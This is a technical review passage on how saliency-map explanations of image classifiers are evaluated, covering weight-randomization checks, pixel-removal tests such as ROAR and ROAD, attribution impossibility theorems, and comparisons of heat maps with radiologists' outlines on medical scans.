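*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures affected the result of the sanity checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it. An untrained network also responds to the only object in the picture, so its map may look much the same. The similarity could come from the task rather than from a defect in the method.

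Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. They also paired photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network, but only the espresso, which determined the label, for the trained one.

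These example maps refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They were judged by eye, but they show the kind of differences that the original tests looked for. They don't show that the map of the bone X-ray depends on the model, since that map stayed the same when the weights were randomized. An engineer who wants to use the method on X-rays needs to test it on X-rays, because success with images of espressos and baboons offers little reassurance.

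Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients in the weight test but clearly better when they hid highly scored regions and measured the effect on the model's output. They give two reasons to distrust the weight test as a way to rank methods.

One problem with the weight-randomization test is that noisy maps score well on it. Structural similarity depends on how much two patches vary together, and patches of independent noise don't vary together, so a method that returned a new random map each time would get a low similarity and therefore an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may account for some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights.

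Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers unchanged, and these still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others. Suppose a randomly weighted neuron receives two equally large groups of activations, one ten times stronger than the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong group raises the neuron's total, there is only about a 3% chance that the weak group raises it more. The strongly activated parts of the image therefore tend to dominate the output whatever the new weights are, and a faithful map should keep highlighting them.

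Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, which has such connections, the class scores remained strongly related to the original ones. They computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward through the network in proportion to each input's contribution. The maps hardly changed, which was appropriate because the model's output had not changed much either.

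Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the model does. But they object to giving a method a higher score when its map changes more, and would use the test only to decide whether the weights affect the map at all.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried several fixes to the scrambling test. The simplest was to scramble the layers from the bottom up, so that no learned patterns reach the higher layers. On two networks trained on photographs, accuracy fell to chance after the first step whether scrambling began at the top or the bottom, but the maps changed faster when it began at the bottom. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by scrambling from the top, now looked more sensitive to the weights.

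To reduce noise, they averaged the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. This made plain gradients and SmoothGrad seem less sensitive but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other. Noise had made the gradient methods look more sensitive, as Binder and colleagues suspected, but by these figures it accounted for only a small part of the gap.

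Their other revision does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly across the bins and low when most fall into a few. The result is the relative rise in entropy once every weight is random:

(entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network should give a less informative map, with higher entropy. Measured by this rise in entropy, guided backpropagation ranks above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. But the entropy depends only on how many pixels have each score, not on where they are. If scrambling the network moved the highlight from a fish to the man holding it without changing the mix of scores, the measured rise would be zero.

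Neither revision gives a dependable ranking. In some settings, the entropy test ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each version of the test gave stable results under small disturbances and reacted to large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The only result that held for every saliency method was that its maps changed at least somewhat. This shows that every method depends on the model's weights to some degree, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

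### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both. They scored the changes by eye on 15 detections, giving points for signs such as a change of texture and taking them away for others, such as maps that still looked like an edge detector's output:

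| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

With Faster R-CNN, scrambling the weights left a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps, which kept their structural similarity high. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. That may be partly because guided backpropagation changes from detector to detector. On EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs, it is the same as the plain gradient.

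Padmanabhan and colleagues also give conflicting verdicts. In the discussion, they conclude that every method passes the weight test, but in the conclusion, they say that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The label test can't support the second statement, because they ran it only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris, and every method passed. It is safest to test the particular combination of detector and method in use. The Glacier Bay seal detector, for instance, is a Faster R-CNN, but its maps came from methods the study did not cover.

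### Vision transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends the weight test to ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. After the whole network was scrambled, maps from one form of LRP still had an unsigned rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were among those closest to zero. But on the same model, plain gradients had the worst results on all three measures of what happens when highly scored pixels are altered, and other forms of LRP had the best. Binder and colleagues found the same disagreement between tests in convolutional networks.

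The paper also compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats a backward pass as a large set of paths from the output to the pixels, and measures how differently two networks distribute weight among those paths. Scrambling changed this distribution drastically even where the maps stayed similar. The method's calculation therefore depended on the learned weights, but much of the difference disappeared when the software combined the paths into one score per pixel. This finding may help researchers design better methods, but it does not help a park manager who sees only the map.

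### What failing and passing show

A method that gives nearly the same map for a fully scrambled network as for the trained one is unsuitable for any purpose that depends on what the network learned. An engineer can't use it to find a shortcut or decide what to retrain, and an ecologist can't use it to defend a particular count. If maps from a scrambled seal detector also peaked inside the boxes around the seals, the peaks would not show that the trained detector had learned to recognise seals. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map might still reveal something about the network's design.

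The evidence is strongest when every weight is random and the images come from the intended use. If only the top layers are random, the map may stay the same because the model still behaves much as it did before. A map that passes the test with its positive and negative signs can fail once they are removed, so the engineer should test the version that people will see.

Passing the weight test establishes much less than failing it. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would do very well because its map would change completely whenever a layer was scrambled, yet the map would explain nothing. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduces a new explanation method and tests it by scrambling the network from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. The maps lost their structure after the first layer was scrambled.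 The paper takes this as confirmation that they depend on the learned weights, which is an appropriately limited conclusion. Testing whether the maps highlight the parts of the image that the network used requires changing the image rather than the network.

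## Whether removing the highlighted pixels changes the decision

If a saliency map correctly shows which parts of an image mattered, hiding those parts should change the model's output more than hiding others. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two tests, deletion and insertion. They wanted a score that did not depend on boxes drawn by people, because a model may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. If maps were scored against a box around the car, one that correctly highlighted the road would score lower.

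### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test blanks out an image's pixels in batches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the model's confidence after each batch until no pixels are left. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the image hidden. A faithful map gives the highest scores to the pixels the model relied on, so the confidence should fall early and the area should be small. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the confidence should rise early and a larger area is better.

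Here are the deletion results for two maps of the same photograph, with made-up numbers:

| Share of the image hidden | 0% | 50% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map A's order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Confidence, map B's order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

With map A, the confidence averages 0.6 over the first half of the curve and 0.2 over the second, so the area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. With map B, the averages are 0.85 and 0.45, so the area is 0.65. Map A ranks better because its area is smaller.

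Only the map's ranking of the pixels affects the deletion score. A map that gives the seal 10 and the ice 9.9 gets the same score as one that gives the seal 10 and the ice 0, although the two heat maps would look very different.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a ResNet-50 network, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 on deletion and 0.677 on insertion. Their own method, RISE, did better, with 0.108 and 0.727. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model confident. Its lead is not surprising, because this procedure is close to what the tests measure. *Learn to Rank* (2026) goes further and trains a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion, which makes sense only to the extent that the tests measure faithfulness.

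### What a blank patch does to a model

The main flaw in tests that blank out the highlighted pixels is that the altered images are unlike any in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the lost evidence and how much from the noise that removal introduces.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the clean photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there. The original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such damage.

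The replacement can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, but kept a solid colour for deletion because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contained.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 saliency methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing pixels with noise, a single colour, shuffled parts of the image and other fillings. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filling. The paper finds the same problem even in a model that is a weighted sum of the pixels. Replacing a pixel in such a model changes the score by the pixel's weight times the difference between its old and new values, so the order of replacement that lowers the score fastest depends on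 the new values. The baseline in integrated gradients matters for the same reason.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to fix the unfamiliarity problem with a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each saliency method, they computed a map for every image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the altered images. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. If a method finds the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

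Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than randomly chosen pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two related methods did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. They did not test Grad-CAM.

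These results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they appear, because the retrained network is not the one that the map explains. Birchfield's network relied on a white square in the corner of automobile pictures, so a faithful map would highlight that corner. If an engineer erased the corner from every picture and retrained, the new network could learn to recognise wheels and fur instead, and its accuracy might hardly drop. ROAR would then give the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can stay high when other pixels carry the same information, and they test several levels of removal partly for this reason.

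Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar weakness. Each example consisted of 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. When the other 12 were removed first, the original model's performance fell quickly, while the retrained models lost nothing until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But in their formula, all 16 numbers share a random disturbance much larger than the signal, and a model fitted to such data would use the 12 to help cancel it out. The original model therefore probably relied on the 12, even though ROAR correctly found that they carried no information about the label.

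### Filling in the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights blanks out the object, but a retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the positions of the removed pixels was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% with full pictures.

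An alternative called ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all their values together.

This made the results much more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first should rank saliency methods in roughly the same way. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a solid colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out, which cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, the test also evaluates the original model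 again.

Consistent tests can still share a bias, and ROAR and ROAD both seem to favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first removed pixels from bird photographs without using any map. Retrained networks were still right 71% of the time when a random half of the pixels was missing, but only 28% of the time when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Pixels next to a small, scattered hole show much the same thing as the missing ones, while a large hole removes most of those neighbours too.

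Blurring saliency maps before running the tests improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. It made little consistent difference to Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. That coarseness may help explain why Grad-CAM did well in an earlier ROAR test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). In that test, removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy. The paper suggested that smoothness explained Grad-CAM's better result. After smoothing, the maps from the paper's own method performed as well as Grad-CAM's.

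### Breast MRI scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the filling can matter in a medical model. The researchers used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, and trained a vision transformer to predict the label.

They compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout ignore the class. The other five depend on it: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, gradient attention rollout, and two more ways of weighting attention by gradients, Grad-SAM and GMAR. The software hid 5% of the patches at a time in four different ways. It painted them black, painted them white, gave them the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking, which stops the transformer from taking in any information from a patch. Lower deletion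 scores are better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM did far better than a random order with attention masking, but was barely distinguishable from it with black patches, where the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. An engineer who ran only the black-patch test could have concluded that Grad-CAM maps of this model were worthless.

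The scores in the black column probably come from a model whose output no longer depended on the scan. The researchers used a black ten standard deviations below the average brightness, outside the range of the test scans. A three-class model that gives the same output for every input has an average confidence of one third across the classes, and every score in that column is close to one third. Once the output has stopped changing, the choice of which patches to remove next hardly affects the score.

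The researchers consider attention masking the most principled of the four, since it removes a patch without adding false brightness. It also produced the widest gap between the methods, although that does not by itself prove the test is right. Attention masking works only on transformers, and a scan with missing patches may still differ from the images the network was trained on.

With attention masking, Grad-CAM also had the best insertion score, 0.637 against 0.505 for a random order. Gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead on deletion when the researchers counted only the first 30% of patches, the ones shown in the warmest colours. The two methods scored about equally well overall but produced noticeably different maps of scans with no lesion, so a good removal score does not identify one correct map.

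Part of Grad-CAM's lead came from computing its maps for a specific class. For a fairer comparison with attention maps, the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps for all three classes, counting both positive and negative gradients. Its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. The averaging matters for comparing the methods, but a radiologist who asks why the model predicted "malignant" wants a map for that class.

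The study covers one task and one poor network, which classified 57% of the test samples correctly and missed nearly half of the malignant cases. The researchers do not know whether the ranking would hold for a better network. The paper also gives two attention-masking scores for GMAR, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, but the leading methods would be the same with either score.

### Neat maps and broad maps

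The sign-language study, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, compared Grad-CAM with its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps were neater, with the colour tightly on the fingers. The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. The broader maps did better on every measure:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
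|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

When the researchers kept only the highlighted part of each image, the model's confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the model uses the whole hand and that the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps leave out evidence it needs. If so, the sharper maps are less faithful to how the model makes its decision.

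The conclusion is plausible, but the 97% and 54% are weak support for it, because a broader map leaves more of the image visible whether or not the extra area matters. Deletion and insertion are fairer tests because they hide or restore the same number of pixels at each step. But a compact map may give most pixels a score of zero, which makes their order arbitrary and can worsen the map's score later in the curve.

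Beating a random order is also a weak test. Removing pixels in random order leaves scattered holes, and Song and colleagues' results with rectangles show that scattered holes can do much less damage than one large hole. If the hand is usually near the middle of the photograph, a map that highlights the centre of every image might also do well. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that saliency benchmarks have long corrected for this centre bias. The sign-language study did not control for it, so we cannot tell from its figures how much Grad-CAM adds beyond highlighting the centre.

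### The impossibility theorems

Removal tests compare maps by how much the model's output changes when the highlighted pixels are removed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the more basic question of what anyone can infer about a model's behaviour from the scores alone. Its theorems cover methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each pixel, each pixel's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

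Three models with a single pixel as input show the difficulty. The baseline value is 0, the photograph's value is 1, and each model's output follows straight lines between the values in the table:

| | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Effect of darkening the pixel slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Model B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
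| Model C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |

Completeness requires the score to be 1 in every case, because the output always rises by 1 between the baseline and the photograph. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether darkening the pixel would lower the output, raise it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any image and any pixel, under two assumptions. First, the pixel must be able to vary around its actual value, and the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in the required way near the image and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

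Suppose an auditor wants to use the scores to decide whether a model responds to changes in a hospital tag on an X-ray. The theorem limits any rule the auditor might adopt:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the rule flags models that respond to the tag, and specificity is how reliably it clears models that do not, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. If the rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging each model that uses the tag, it also has at least an 80% chance of flagging at least one model that ignores the tag. Flagging models by tossing a weighted coin would do as well. The proof also applies to groups of pixels, so looking at regions does not avoid the problem.

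This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and used the scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. On tabular data, these three simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image tests are harsh, though, because people rarely use a heat map to judge the effect of a single pixel.

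Integrated gradients was also never meant to predict the effect of small changes. Its score of 1 for model A correctly accounts for the difference from the baseline. But people who use saliency maps to look for shortcuts easily mistake a high score for proof that changing the pixel would change the decision, and a score of zero for proof that it would not.

The theorem's counterexamples need only two straight pieces away from the image, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because it concerns highly complex models. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for individual features fail on some very simple functions when features are correlated, and offers a partial remedy by scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a computer-checked proof, that when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no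 ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

All the methods Bilodeau and colleagues study still recover a model's behaviour if the model is a weighted sum. The plain gradient also reliably shows whether the output will respond to small enough changes to one pixel. Their theorem does not rule out Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM is not complete, but that is no evidence in its favour.

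For larger changes, the dependable approach is to make the change and rerun the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. If changing the watermark's pixels by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time, and the procedure never flags a model that ignores the watermark. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for someone who already suspects a particular feature. A saliency map can still help by suggesting which feature to test.

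## How heat maps compare with experts' markings on medical images

Medical researchers often judge a heat map by checking whether it marks the same place a radiologist would. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. But if a hospital only wants to show its doctors where a finding is, the location matters more than how the model reached its answer.

### Overlap and hit rate

To measure overlap, the software turns the heat map into a shape by keeping only the scores above a threshold. It then computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area inside both the shape and the expert's outline, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the outline covers 100 squares of a grid, the shape covers 200, and 60 squares lie in both. Together they cover 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 squares, so the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. The shape covers most of the outlined area, but the IoU is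 low because 140 of the shape's squares lie outside the outline.

With a stricter threshold, the same map might cover 80 squares, 50 of them inside the outline, and the IoU would rise to 50/130, or 0.38. Many researchers therefore set the threshold by a fixed rule, such as Otsu's method, which picks the value that best separates high scores from low ones. The Dice score for the first example is 0.40 rather than 0.25, so Dice figures from one study are not directly comparable with IoU figures from another.

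Hit rate is the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel falls inside the expert's outline, so it doesn't measure how well the highlighted area matches the outline's shape. Large findings are easier to hit, since a random point has a 30% chance of landing inside an outline that covers 30% of the image.

### Seven saliency methods against radiologists

Much of the evidence comes from CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. The researchers who released it in 2022 compared seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, EigenCAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three convolutional networks, and the other four methods on only one of these, DenseNet-121. They averaged each map over several saved versions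 of a network. The best single version overlapped less with the radiologists' outlines for all ten findings, so a hospital with a single network should expect somewhat worse results.

Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines on 668 test X-rays from 500 patients. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark. It was highest for enlarged hearts, where the average IoU was still only 0.720. The main comparison covered only X-rays that contained the finding, because these three radiologists knew which findings were present and the maps would otherwise have been penalised for the network's wrong diagnoses.

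Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but its average IoU was still 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its average hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. The maps also located tubes, pacemakers and other devices poorly. The network identified very accurately which X-rays contained a device, but the peak of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

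Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) its IoU was more than double theirs. Radiologists may draw the edges of a hazy area so differently that a broad heat map region matches one radiologist's outline better than a colleague's careful outline does. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

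Heat maps overlapped least with experts' markings on small, elongated and irregular findings. On a fitted line, the IoU rose by about 0.57 from the smallest to the largest example of a finding, and fell by about 0.43 from the least to the most elongated. The researchers fitted each feature separately, so some of the apparent effect of shape may be due to size.

They also found higher overlap when the network was more confident, and suggest that heat maps could be safer to use in those cases. The support for this is weak, because in the overlap analysis the software blanked the map whenever the network's probability was below a cut-off. A blank map cannot overlap with anything, so the blanking itself created part of the relationship. Higher confidence was also associated with a better hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

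### An average outline as a competitor

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) added a very low standard to the high one set by radiologists. They averaged the experts' outlines from their training and validation images into a single mask and used it for every patient. This method requires no model and does not depend on the patient's X-ray.

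They tested eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia. They also trained networks to locate the findings directly: a U-Net, which labels every pixel, for pneumothorax, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, for pneumonia. Their measure considers every possible threshold. At each one, precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the outline and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with 1 as the maximum:

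| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, no model | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the only saliency method that did significantly better than the average outline on either set, but it failed the weight test on both. After Arun and colleagues scrambled all the network's weights, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients usually resemble each other. Its good location scores are therefore poor evidence that it showed what the network had learned. On the pneumonia set, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better with random weights than with trained ones.

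Guided backpropagation passed this version of the weight test on both sets, while plain gradients failed on pneumothorax. This is nearly the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found, possibly because of how the pass mark was set. To pass, a method had to score below the usual similarity between its own maps of different patients, which is harder for a noisy method because its maps have little in common.

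Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of maps. On the pneumothorax set, structural similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for the outputs of two U-Nets. The U-Nets' score is probably inflated because their output is blank over most of the image. Two networks can also reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Still, a doctor might reasonably be puzzled if a software update moved the highlighted area without changing the diagnosis.

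*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the overlap between heat maps and experts' regions varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. A published overlap score for one network may therefore not hold for a retrained copy.

### Transformers and general-purpose models

These results come from convolutional networks, and heat maps from newer models still match experts' markings less well than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the peak of the Grad-CAM heat map fell inside the experts' outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and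 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

A doctor would normally see a heat map only for findings the model flags. Among flagged findings with a reference outline, the DenseNet's hit rate rose to 68.7% and the transformer's fell to 15.1%.

Grad-CAM may be part of the reason the transformer's heat maps agree poorly with experts' markings. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, trained transformers on four tasks and had experts draw boxes on 50 images for each. On breast MRI scans, the Grad-CAM peak fell on the tumour at most 12% of the time, while last-layer attention reached 52%. A method designed for transformers, which carries gradients and relevance scores back through every layer, had the best overlap with the experts' boxes in 13 of 16 comparisons.

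*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) instead favours Grad-CAM for blood cell images and breast ultrasound scans. It compared Grad-CAM only with gradient attention rollout, so it does not contradict Chung and colleagues. The best method for a transformer seems to depend on the task, and rankings from convolutional networks can't be assumed to hold for transformers.

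Models that link images with text also locate small findings poorly. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven such models locate 36 findings in 12,601 cases, using attention or similarity maps. The best model had a hit rate of 83.7% on a pneumonia set, 33.4% on CheXlocalize and 5.6% on a pneumothorax set. Models pretrained on chest X-rays did better than general ones. The benchmark's main overlap figures use whichever threshold gave the best result, so they are on the high side.

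Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, asked chatbot-style models for a location outright. They laid an 8 by 8 grid over each CheXlocalize X-ray, told the model which finding was present, and asked for the square where it was most prominent:

| Source of the location | Average hit rate over nine findings |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 59.9% |
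| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% |
| Random square | 11.9% |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, which may do better. Even if they do, the squares are answers to a question rather than saliency maps.

Three-dimensional scans are harder still, because the map must also highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none accurately marked its core. *EXACT* (2026) describes a foundation model, a large model meant to serve many tasks, for chest CT. On one set of 1,102 cases, the model located abnormalities with a Dice score of 0.096 before any fine-tuning for that task. Three rivals scored much lower, between 0.004 and 0.032, but 0.096 is still very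 little overlap.

### What a low or high score shows

A low score can come from an unfaithful map or from a faithful one that is too coarse. The DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues used reduces an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. If a nodule measures 16 by 16 pixels and the map highlights exactly the cell that contains it, the IoU is 256/1,024, or 0.25, even though the map could hardly be more accurate at that resolution.

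Overlap with experts' markings also depends on the heat map method. *DD-CAM* (2026) proposes keeping only a minimal set of feature maps that preserves the model's decision. Its IoU on NIH X-rays was 0.263, 4.4 times Grad-CAM's. Some of Grad-CAM's poor overlap therefore probably comes from the method rather than from the model using the wrong part of the image.

A low score may also mean that the model uses evidence outside the experts' outline. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax although much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. If a model relied on the tube, a faithful map would get a low score. The CheXlocalize researchers accept that their results cannot distinguish a bad map from a bad model, and they worry that a hospital could reject a sound model because of a bad map. An engineer would need other tests to tell whether the map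 or the model is at fault, such as editing the tube out of the X-ray and running the model again.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because anatomy makes many locations predictable. GPT-4 had a hit rate of 89.1% for enlarged hearts, compared with 72.0% for GPT-5, by consistently choosing squares near the centre of the image. It also chose central squares for fluid in the lungs, often over the heart, and scored badly.

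In Chung and colleagues' results for inflammation of the oesophagus, a transformer trained from scratch classified only 69% of the images correctly, but its attention peak fell inside the experts' box 98% of the time. Three pretrained versions classified about 85% correctly, and their peaks fell inside the box 82% to 96% of the time. The least accurate model had the best-placed maps, probably because the boxes were so large that they were hard to miss.

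Overlap scores also leave out false alarms, the cases in which a doctor most needs a warning, because a finding that isn't there has no outline to compare with the map. Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, relative to the share of the image that the chest filled. For the DenseNet, correct and false alarms had nearly the same concentration, with medians between 1.55 and 1.67, where 1 means no concentration. This is a loose standard, since a map can stay within the chest and be nowhere near the supposed lesion, but it is roughly what a hurried reader would check.

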